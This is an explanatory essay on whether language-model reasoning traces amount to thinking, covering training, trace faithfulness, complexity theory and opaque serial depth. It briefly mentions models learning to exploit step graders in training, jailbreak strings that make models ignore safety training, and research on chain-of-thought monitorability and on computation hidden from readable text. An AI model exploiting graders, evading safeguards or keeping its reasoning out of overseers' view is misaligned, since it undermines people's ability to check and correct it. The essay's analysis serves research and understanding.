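# Are reasoning tokens a model's actual thinking? The claim, the arguments, and what follows for inference-time scaling

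## How a reasoning model writes before it answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate text before it answers. If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model first writes out its working (a division, a remainder, another division) and then gives the answer. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, the working may take anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A token is a word or part of one. Companies call this text "thinking". The usual technical name is *reasoning trace*, and researchers disagree about whether either name fits.

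The dispute is about what the text before a reasoning model's answer is and what it does, not about whether the models work. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A year earlier, reasoning models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, collects the views of several critics, and none of them denies such results. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who rejects the word "thinking" for reasoning traces, responded to the unit distance proof with "We are in wondrous times."

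### Tokens, forward passes and activations

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each with its own number. For example, the digit 2 is number 17 and the full stop is number 13 in the vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with open weights (anyone can download the trained parameters and run them). The model receives all its input as a list of these numbers.

One run of the network over that list is a *forward pass*. The network turns each token into a long row of numbers and reworks those rows through a fixed series of layers, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, which people can't read as they would read text. At the end, the network gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the list, and runs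 the network again. This repeats until the model generates a token that means "stop".

A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is trivial or very hard, and a model gets more passes only by generating more tokens. The loop feeds the chosen token back in at the bottom of the network, not the activations that led to it. In practice the software stores the activations for earlier tokens so that later passes can use them without computing them again, but if someone wipes the store and feeds in the same tokens, the network rebuilds it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* when they discuss a model that generates "aha" in the middle of a trace. They point out that the next pass differs from the previous one only by that one extra token in its input. This is true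 of the input, but it leaves open how much one extra token can change the activations.

### A sample in 36 tokens

OpenAI (2025) gives a small example in its guide to Harmony, gpt-oss's message format. The user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model first generates a message labeled "analysis", which reads 'User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer.' It then generates a message labeled "final", which reads '2 + 2 = 4.' The guide also prints the whole output as token IDs, so readers can count how many tokens go to each part.

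| Part of the output | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening markers | 3 | a marker that announces a channel, the word "analysis", a marker that the text begins |
| Trace | 18 | the restated question and the two short remarks |
| Markers in between | 6 | end of message, start of a new one, the word "assistant", then the channel "final" |
| Answer | 8 | the sum and its result |
| Closing marker | 1 | the signal to stop |

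The network generates the trace and the answer with the same parameters in the same loop, and the digit 2 is token 17 in both. The model generates the markers as tokens too. A program outside the model detects them and sends the words after "analysis" to one stream and the words after "final" to another. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that the place where the reasoning ends up is "a learned convention". Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, similarly describes its own models' thinking block as "still generated content, like the text block that follows it".

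Models don't always keep their reasoning in the part of the output set aside for it. Ronacher has seen older models, with thinking switched off, write their working into a command-line tool that they had discard it. Google Cloud's *Pensando*, the Portuguese edition of its guide to the Gemini models, warns that when a developer sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget to zero, the visible text may still look like reasoning.

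Text can even control how much a model reasons. In gpt-oss, a developer sets the amount by writing a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the instructions at the top of the conversation. The model learned during training to generate longer or shorter traces depending on that line, and the generation loop has no separate setting for it.

The two kinds of text do differ in position and treatment. The answer comes second, so every answer token has the whole trace in its input. In the sample, the network produces the "4" with "Simple arithmetic" already in its input. AI companies also hold the trace to a looser standard. OpenAI warns that it did not train the traces of gpt-oss to the safety standards of the final channel, and tells developers not to show them to users. Traces are also often discarded after the answer. Once gpt-oss has answered, the software should drop the trace before the user's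 next question, unless the model is in the middle of using a tool. OpenAI's hosted models also dropped earlier traces by default until GPT-5.6, which keeps them available in later turns.

### From a prompting trick to outcome reward

The practice began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more logic and math problems when the prompt included worked examples or simply asked them to think step by step. The models had no special training for this.

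OpenAI made the working a target of training in o1, which it announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the model's chain of thought, OpenAI's name for the trace, but gives few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more when it released its R1 models in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is still a good source on what the training rewards.

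The simplest version, R1-Zero, learned as follows. For each question the model generated 16 complete outputs, trace and answer together. A program then checked the final answers, against the known solution in mathematics or against a set of test cases in programming. A correct answer earned a reward. So did putting the trace and the answer inside the required tags, with equal weight. DeepSeek then turned each output's total reward $r_i$ into a score relative to the rest of its group:

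$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags properly and four of them reach the right answer. Each of those four scores about +1.7, and each of the other twelve about −0.6. The training step then makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable, within limits that keep each change small. This is called *outcome reward*. The score applies to the whole output and isn't based on the individual steps, so if a muddled trace ends in the right number, training makes that trace more probable too.

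DeepSeek didn't train a second network to grade the reasoning steps because it had observed that models in long training runs learn to exploit such graders. Without one, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run, while its traces grew much longer.

The released R1, unlike R1-Zero, had some training that targeted the content of its traces. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. Those examples partly explain the chatty tone of R1's traces. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, which slightly reduced performance. For general requests, a safety reward judged the entire response, including the trace,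 while a helpfulness reward judged only the final summary. None of these extra rewards tested whether a step was correct.

Kambhampati and colleagues similarly write that the usual training favours outputs that end in verified answers but does not guarantee that the trace is right. Outsiders have to infer this for the leading closed models, because their inner workings are trade secrets.

### Hidden traces and the summaries that replace them

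The "thinking" panel of a leading commercial model shows a summary, not the raw trace. OpenAI has withheld raw traces since o1, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic adopted the same policy, which still holds in late 2026. OpenAI offers developers an optional summary but no access to the raw tokens, according to its guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic states in its guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summaries, and on Anthropic's newer models developers have to request them. Google also returns only summaries through its Gemini interface. The panel in Google Cloud shows summarised steps, although one line in the guide, which extends to Gemini 4 Neon, refers to inspecting the whole thinking process. Customers of all three companies pay for the full trace.

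A summary can be a poor stand-in for the reasoning a model generated. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, while the summary of the reasoning runs to more than 70, in the first person, and includes the idea of adding a hint of Parisian charm. A summariser produced that text, and readers can't compare it with what the model generated. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought for the unit distance proof, but the published text was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model.

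Open-weight models are the exception. DeepSeek's R1 displays its full traces, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its traces too. Outside researchers therefore normally need an open-weight model to test whether deleting a step from a trace, or replacing it with nonsense, changes the answer. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in such models, especially small ones, may not carry over to the newest commercial systems.

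### Spending more computation on one question

*Inference-time scaling* means using more computation when a model answers, rather than during training, to get a better answer. OpenAI reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more computation at either stage. Developers can add computation at inference in sequence or in parallel. In *sequential scaling*, the model writes a longer trace or repeatedly revises a draft, so that later text builds on earlier text. In *parallel scaling*, the model makes several independent attempts at the same question, and some procedure then selects one or combines them.

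The simplest such procedure is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. The software runs the model on the same question many times, and random sampling makes the attempts differ. It then ignores the traces and returns the most common final answer. This raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%, although no attempt had any other attempt in its input.

Voting, or choosing the most common answer from many attempts, helps when the errors are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and the rest are split evenly among six wrong answers, 10% each. A single attempt will probably fail, but a vote among a hundred attempts will almost certainly pick the right answer. If instead 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer and only 30% give the right one, adding more votes makes the wrong result more likely.

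More elaborate systems replace the count with a verifier, which may be another model or a conventional program. The verifier tests each candidate, and the system keeps one that passes. If the verifier also outputs a reason for a failure, the software can add that reason to the model's input for the next attempt, which makes the process partly sequential again.

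## What the claim says and the argument for it

Someone who calls a reasoning trace "thinking" may be making any of four claims. Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 again. A typical trace divides 1071 by 462 and writes down the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. The claims about this trace are:

1. The *causal claim*: the trace is part of the computation that yields the answer. Without writing 147, the model would not have reached 21, or would have reached it less often.
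2. The *content claim*: the trace has its effect through what it says. Later forward passes use "147" as the number 147.
3. The *faithfulness claim*: the trace truly describes the process inside the network. The model got 147 by dividing, as the trace says, and not by some shortcut.
4. The *thinking claim*: producing the trace is thinking, in the sense in which a person who works through the same divisions is thinking.

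None of these requires the steps to be correct. If the model wrongly wrote 157 for the first remainder and continued correctly from there, it would end up with 1 instead of 21, and the content of the false step would have caused the error. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which describes a language model as a Turing machine with several tapes, similarly distinguishes three possible faults in which a trace is wrong, misdescribes the computation, or is ignored by later passes.

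### Accepting some of the claims and rejecting others

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) accept the causal claim but reject the faithfulness claim. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, do some of the calculation without recording it, and perhaps use private abbreviations. Everything that survives from one interval to the next is on the board, yet a visitor could easily misread it. The words on the board correspond to a language model's tokens, and each ten-second interval corresponds to a forward pass.

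They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A simple function can compute each number from the earlier ones and add it to the list. It uses the 14 to compute the 42, but the list doesn't show how. A different function might compute two numbers per call and write only the second, which would leave 1, 5 and 42. Another might add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took the 24 for a Catalan number would be wrong.

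The disguised list shows that the content claim is ambiguous. The 24 represents the number 14 in a code that the function can use, but it is not used as the number 24. Most of the dispute is about ordinary meaning, the meaning a human reader would find in the text, and I stated the claim in that sense above.

 The thinking claim could perhaps survive on the looser reading, since a mathematician who works in private shorthand is still thinking.

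Kambhampati and colleagues accept the causal claim but doubt the content claim as well. They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is a *prompt augmentation*, meaning extra text that makes the model more likely to succeed. For a task $T$ and added text $PA$:

$$P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

Training would then teach the model to generate its own helpful additions, and the inequality doesn't require them to be readable by people. They cite jailbreaks as a precedent. These are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, and some work by adding strings that are gibberish to people. They ask whether a person could logically follow how the prompt and the tokens lead to the solution, which is mostly a question about content. Their title criticizes the word "thinking", but they say their main argument isn't about whether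 the tokens amount to human-like reasoning, which they consider hard to define.

Others defend the thinking claim outright. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The engineer Debasish Ray Chawdhuri concludes in a guest essay for VentureBeat that reasoning models almost certainly can think. The essay compares the trace to inner speech and the model's abandoned attempts to human backtracking, and it treats success on problems that require thinking as the ultimate test. But a model that solved the same problems without a trace would also pass that test, so passing it can't show that generating the trace is thinking.

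### The argument in three premises

A stronger argument for the thinking claim goes through the causal and content claims:

1. On some problems, a reasoning model reaches the answer only because it generated the earlier tokens.
2. Those tokens have their effect through their content.
3. Getting from a question to an answer through steps that have content, each responsive to the last, is thinking.

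So, on those problems, generating the tokens is thinking.

The conclusion is about the activity of generating the tokens, which includes the forward passes. The tokens by themselves are not thinking, just as a page of long division is not. Every token the model generates is also output, which is consistent with the conclusion, since a person who thinks aloud also produces speech.

The argument doesn't assume that traces are faithful. A trace could omit or misdescribe much of what happens in the network and still consist of meaningful steps that lead to the answer. Evidence that traces are unfaithful therefore weakens the argument only if it also shows that their content makes no difference to the answer.

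Complexity theory and experiments that delete steps bear on premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to test, because a trace that reads well may still affect the answer in some way other than through its content. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) asks what an outside observer can justifiably infer from traces alone, and points out that researchers rarely test the validity of natural-language traces directly because no program can check them. There is also a small gap between premises 2 and 3, since each step could affect the answer through its content without depending on the others. The evidence therefore has to show both that the answer depends on the steps and that later steps depend on earlier ones.

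Premise 3 is philosophical, and it uses a broad definition of thinking. The Catalan function gets from a question to an answer through meaningful steps, each computed from the earlier ones, but few people would say that a ten-line program thinks. A defender can accept that the program thinks or add conditions, such as flexibility across subjects or the ability to notice a mistake. Philosophical accounts of reasoning offer several such conditions, and the model would have to meet any the defender adds.

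Applying the argument to inference-time scaling takes two further premises. The first is that premises 1 to 3 still hold when drafts are passed between calls. Within a single trace, every pass has all the earlier tokens in its input, whereas a new call may receive only a draft or a summary. The second is that more tokens mean more thinking. This doesn't follow from premises 1 to 3, since a trace can contain a few necessary steps and a lot of padding. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) calls the commonly assumed link between trace length and task difficulty misleading.

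### Where thinking stops and answering begins

The argument is about the steps leading to an answer, so it depends on being able to distinguish those steps from the answer. The network generates both in the same way, so we can't distinguish them by how they are generated.

The simplest rule counts whatever the model generates between a start marker and an end marker as thinking. The markers differ between models. gpt-oss has an "analysis" channel, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists a pair of "think" tags for Qwen3-14B and a channel named "thought" for Gemma 4. Software can apply this rule exactly, but the rule rests on a convention.

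A rule based on function counts text as thinking if the model uses it to compute a later result, and as answering if it addresses a reader. The model uses every token except the last in some later computation, so the distinction is a matter of degree and a passage can be both.

Thinking can also be distinguished from answering by what training rewards. Text is answering if the grader scores what it says, and thinking if it matters only through its effect on the result. Levy and colleagues use this distinction when they argue that training shapes the answer to present a solution, while outcome reward leaves the trace free to take any form that helps. In practice, training sometimes scores the text of the trace too, as DeepSeek's language and safety rewards for R1 did.

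The table shows how each rule applies to four hard cases, assuming the grader reads only the final result unless otherwise noted.

| Case | By marker | By function | By reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps inside an ordinary answer | answering | thinking, if the result depends on them | thinking |
| Explanation after the answer | answering | answering | thinking |
| Tool call | depends on the format | both | thinking |
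| Proof that the user asked for | answering | both, if the model works it out as it writes | answering, if the grader reads the whole proof |

In the lecture slides *LLM Reasoning* (2025), Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind gives an example of steps inside an ordinary answer. The task is to join the last letters of the words "artificial intelligence". A model may reply "le" at once, or it may first write that the last letters are "l" and "e" and then join them. Zhou labels the longer reply "reasoning", although it has no separate trace.

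Larger examples come from hybrid models, which can answer with or without a trace. The software turns thinking off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models by inserting an empty think block before the reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B often reasoned anyway. On one geometry problem, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in its reply and carried on. A second model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in 92–100% of the replies it checked from three Qwen3 models with thinking off. The judge could assess only how the text read, not whether the answers depended on it.

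Two later experiments tested that dependence. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average reply grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. They then took the small part of the trained model's activations that distinguishes thinking on from thinking off and replaced it with values from the original model, and 75% of the improvement disappeared. When they instead tripled the change that training had made to the model's weights, 51% of replies contained the tag that closes a think block, near the end where it would normally come, even though none of those replies had opened one.

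*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) measured the average difference between a model's activations with thinking on and with thinking off. Adding that difference to the original models with thinking off, without any training, recovered 92–110% of the accuracy gained in the best training run. Across nine successfully trained versions, 42–79% of the gain depended on that difference. Shifting the activations in a second direction, based on the clean solution a model writes after deliberating, brought no comparable gain. This is good evidence for dividing by function, because working a problem out and writing it up differ inside the network as well as on the page. However, the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were competition mathematics.

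Explanations that follow the answer are a problem for the reward rule. Suppose a model replies "le" and then adds the sentences about the last letters. The words are the same as in Zhou's longer reply, but they come too late to affect the answer. A grader that checks only the "le" ignores them, so they count as thinking under the reward rule. Kambhampati and colleagues rightly distinguish such explanations from the tokens that come before a solution.

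They also treat tool calls separately. A search query or a command has to make sense to an outside program, and its effects may be impossible to undo. But the result becomes input for what the model generates next, so a call can be both a message and a step in the model's working. The discarded command-line calls Ronacher described had the form of a message but served only as working.

When a user asks for a proof, a model that works it out line by line in its reply uses the same tokens to reason and to answer. If the model has already found the proof in its reasoning trace and copies it out, the reply looks identical but involves little new work.

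Defining reasoning tokens by their function gives the most sensible results in these cases, though it draws no sharp line. The argument's conclusion then also applies to working inside an ordinary reply, but not to any part of a trace that contributes nothing to the answer.

### The objection from naming

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they ought to show. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. He called such hopeful labels *wishful mnemonics*.

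Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the phrase shortly before researchers began prompting models to think step by step. One example is an IBM executive's statement that its Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell also answers the defence that such words are only shorthand, arguing that they can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

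Kambhampati and colleagues cite McDermott and argue that words like "thinking" have done harm in this way, for instance by leading researchers to treat a long trace as a sign of effort. They also report an experiment in which people who saw a trace, or a summary of one, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Because the experiment tested the effect of showing the text rather than naming it, it is stronger evidence against showing traces than against calling them "thinking".

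Premises 1 and 2 of the three-premise argument contain no mental vocabulary, and they remain equally plausible if we apply McDermott's test and call the trace G0034. The word "thinking" appears only in premise 3, which explicitly states when the word applies. The objection therefore works against anyone who infers that a model thinks from the label on its output, but a critic of the three-premise argument still has to reject one of its premises.

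Mental words can also be defended when they help people predict what a machine will do, an argument the computer scientist Jessica Hullman sets out in a blog post, *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026). John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended such words in 1983 where no other description was as convenient, and the philosopher Keith Frankish argues that people can't interact with a language model in any interesting way without treating it as having beliefs and goals. Hullman has some sympathy with this but worries that people slip from speaking "as if" it were true into believing it, and suggests "so-called reasoning" or even "fake thinking trace". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also grant that human-like concepts have often been productive, citing chain-of-thought prompting. The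 word "thinking" helps prediction if it leads people to expect, correctly, that changing a step will change the answer, but hurts it if it leads them to trust a wrong answer because the working looks careful.

Another reply to McDermott is that "reasoning" was never meant to claim so much. Zhou's slides define it as the intermediate tokens between input and output. The blog post *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025) says that a reasoning model is one that generates more tokens before its final answer, and adds, "Nothing more is promised." Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly told Quanta Magazine that what matters is whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it.

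This deflationary definition is harmless as a technical label, but it makes the claim that reasoning models reason true by definition, and therefore uninformative. A row of dots before an answer would count as reasoning, and no experiment could show otherwise. People who adopt the definition also don't always keep to it. Zhou reminds the audience on one slide that language models "are not humans", but writes on another that a "human-like reasoning process emerges" as they generate tokens. The second statement goes well beyond the definition and needs its own evidence.

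## Why some problems need intermediate steps to be written down

According to premise 1, a reasoning model reaches the answer to some problems only because it generated the earlier tokens. The best general reason to believe this is mathematical. One forward pass can do only a limited number of calculations in a row, and some problems need more. If the model writes down a result, it can read it back in the next pass and continue from there.

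### How far a single pass can get

Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer uses only the lists of numbers that the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones. So layer 5 can use what layer 4 has produced up to that point in the text, but nothing from layer 6.

If each step of a calculation needs the previous result, the network has to work through the steps layer by layer. Each layer can do a few steps, so the number of layers limits how many steps one pass can do in sequence. A longer prompt gives the network more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. Stored activations from earlier passes don't raise the limit either, because layer 5 of a later pass can read what earlier passes computed in layer 4, but not what they computed in the last layer.

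When a transformer generates text, only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a transformer therefore has to put some of its reasoning into the trace when a task needs a long enough chain of steps. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer's output at each position contains thousands of numbers. But the next pass can apply every layer to the information in the token.

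### Tracking five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. Someone swaps two of them at a time, and the question is where cup A ends up. A model could write the order after each swap:

| Swap | Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 4 | D B C A E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | D C B A E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | D C B E A |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | B C D E A |
| 5 | 3 and 5 | B C A E D |
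| 6 | 2 and 3 | B A C E D |

Cup A ends up in place 2. To write each line, the model needs only the line above and one swap. When it works out the fifth swap, it can ignore the first four because line 4 already records their combined effect. Five cups can stand in 120 different orders, so each line holds less than 7 bits of information, no matter how many swaps came before. If the model needs to track only cup A, it can write just that cup's places, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 3, 2. The work per line also stays the same, so a shallow network could follow the cups for as long as it kept writing.

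The obvious way for the network to track the cups without writing anything down is to handle one swap per layer until the layers run out. A better method is to combine swaps in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, as do swaps 3 and 4 and swaps 5 and 6. The network can work out all three rearrangements at once and then combine those. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. A deep network could therefore follow a long sequence in one pass if training led it to this method. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough sequence would still need more rounds than the network has layers.

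The problem is difficult because the order of the swaps matters. If someone swaps places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, cup A moves from place 1 to place 3. If they make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in place 2. By contrast, a network that only had to count the swaps involving place 1 could process them all at once.

### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

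Complexity theorists study such limits with *circuits*, which are diagrams of simple gates connected by wires. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the time it needs if all the gates work in parallel. In the four classes of problem that matter here, the number of gates or steps may grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

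- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting easy.
- NC¹ allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The pairing method for the cups belongs here.
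- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class includes the ones before it. In 1986 David Barrington proved that rearranging five objects is as hard as anything in NC¹, meaning a shallow circuit can translate any NC¹ problem into a question about five cups. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so the version with swaps is equally hard. With four cups, the problem is in TC⁰.

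*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) show what fixed-depth transformers can do with different numbers of written steps. The papers make different assumptions about how precisely the network stores its numbers. In the table, *n* is the input length.

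| Written steps | Precision grows slowly with *n* (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Fixed precision (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no more than TC⁰ | no more than AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | no more than L, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory | no more than AC⁰ |
| About *n* | at least every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups | the same |
| Polynomial in *n* | exactly P | exactly P/poly, which is P with a separate program allowed for each input length |

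A finite-state machine reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track the cups because they have only 120 possible orders.

Both papers prove what written steps add by constructing a network. Merrill and Sabharwal's network simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It writes one token per machine step to record what changed, and it recovers the current contents of the tape by looking up the most recent change at the relevant place. Li and colleagues' network simulates a circuit. For each gate, it looks up the values of the two inputs and writes the output as one token. Li and colleagues point out that writing a gate's output back into the network's input resets that output's depth to zero, so the network starts computing the next gate at its bottom layer, however deep that gate was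 in the original circuit.

Li and colleagues explain why a few written steps add little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, log₂ *n* tokens can form only *n* different sequences, so a shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one instead of generating the tokens in order. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise couldn't identify any concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

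Merrill and Sabharwal's general result, for *t*(*n*) written steps, is:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left half means that a transformer with *t* written steps can solve anything a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. The right half means that a computer can simulate the transformer with only enough memory for the written tokens and a small workspace, because it can discard the activations after each pass and recompute them from the tokens. This formalizes the whiteboard from Levy and colleagues.

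The claim that written steps are *necessary* is less secure than the claim that they are sufficient. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions about precision, a transformer that writes nothing stays within TC⁰. This rules out tracking the cups only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which complexity theorists widely believe but both papers had to assume. For the hardest problems in P, such as solving systems of linear equations, the corresponding claim assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P. With fixed precision, a transformer that writes nothing stays within AC⁰, and mathematicians have proved that tracking the cups lies outside AC⁰, so no such assumption is needed. Real models do use fixed precision, typically 16 or 32 bits per number, but the result applies to inputs of unlimited length, and 32 bits are enough to count quite far in practice.

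The sufficiency results also depend on other assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's network uses an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which a layer reads earlier positions) and rescales its numbers slightly more flexibly than standard transformers do. Li and colleagues' construction allows a different network for each input length. These changes are small, but nobody has deployed a model built exactly to either design.

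Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks, including rearranging five objects. They compared three conditions. In the first, the network learned to give only the final answer. In the second, it learned to write the partial results and read them back. In the third, it learned to predict the same partial results while reading the question, but never received them as input. The third is a good control because the partial results also give the network more to learn from, which alone might explain an improvement.

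On the task with five objects, networks that couldn't read partial results back mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that wrote their steps solved the task once they had more than a few layers. On repeated squaring (repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime), a single layer was enough if the network wrote its steps. Shallow networks could do addition with remainders on reasonably long inputs without reading anything back, as the theory predicts for a task that a network can do in parallel. Written steps still helped on longer inputs.

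### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth*, a number that researchers can calculate for a given network and use to compare actual models. It is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a token of text.

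They start with the depth of a function $f$, which is the depth of the shallowest reasonable circuit that computes it:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f} \; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

Each gate may combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table could make any function look shallow. The opaque depth of a whole system is the depth of the deepest stretch between interpretable points. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point, so the opaque depth is that of one forward pass.

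Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies the cutoff at zero. That makes two operations in a row.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (one operation, since all four products happen at once), adds them up (two operations, since it can add them in pairs) and applies the cutoff. That makes four.
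3. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which makes three.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because each sum of eight numbers takes one more round of pairing than a sum of four.

The same method gives the following results for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens:

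| Model | Formula | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds, since someone might find a shallower circuit for the same network. They also count elementary arithmetic operations, and a single useful step of reasoning may take hundreds of those. The length of the text contributes only about 3% of the depth, even at the maximum length. Generating tokens adds far more depth. If the largest of these models generates a trace of 10,000 tokens, its longest chain could contain over 100 million operations, but the chain passes through a token at least once every 11,662 operations.

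### A stricter definition and a statement about Astra

The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgment. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), first published in September 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a stricter definition. A token interrupts the chain only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images as well as prose. Developers also must not have added outputs that lack a meaning people can understand, or modified the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

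These conditions make it possible to calculate the depth before training starts. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, rows of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, it is roughly:

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 60 layers and rows of 4,096 numbers, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the row width would add only 240, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so their results aren't directly comparable.

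No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the figures have grown slowly in recent years. Some of the higher figures are misleading. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their own definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations in full.

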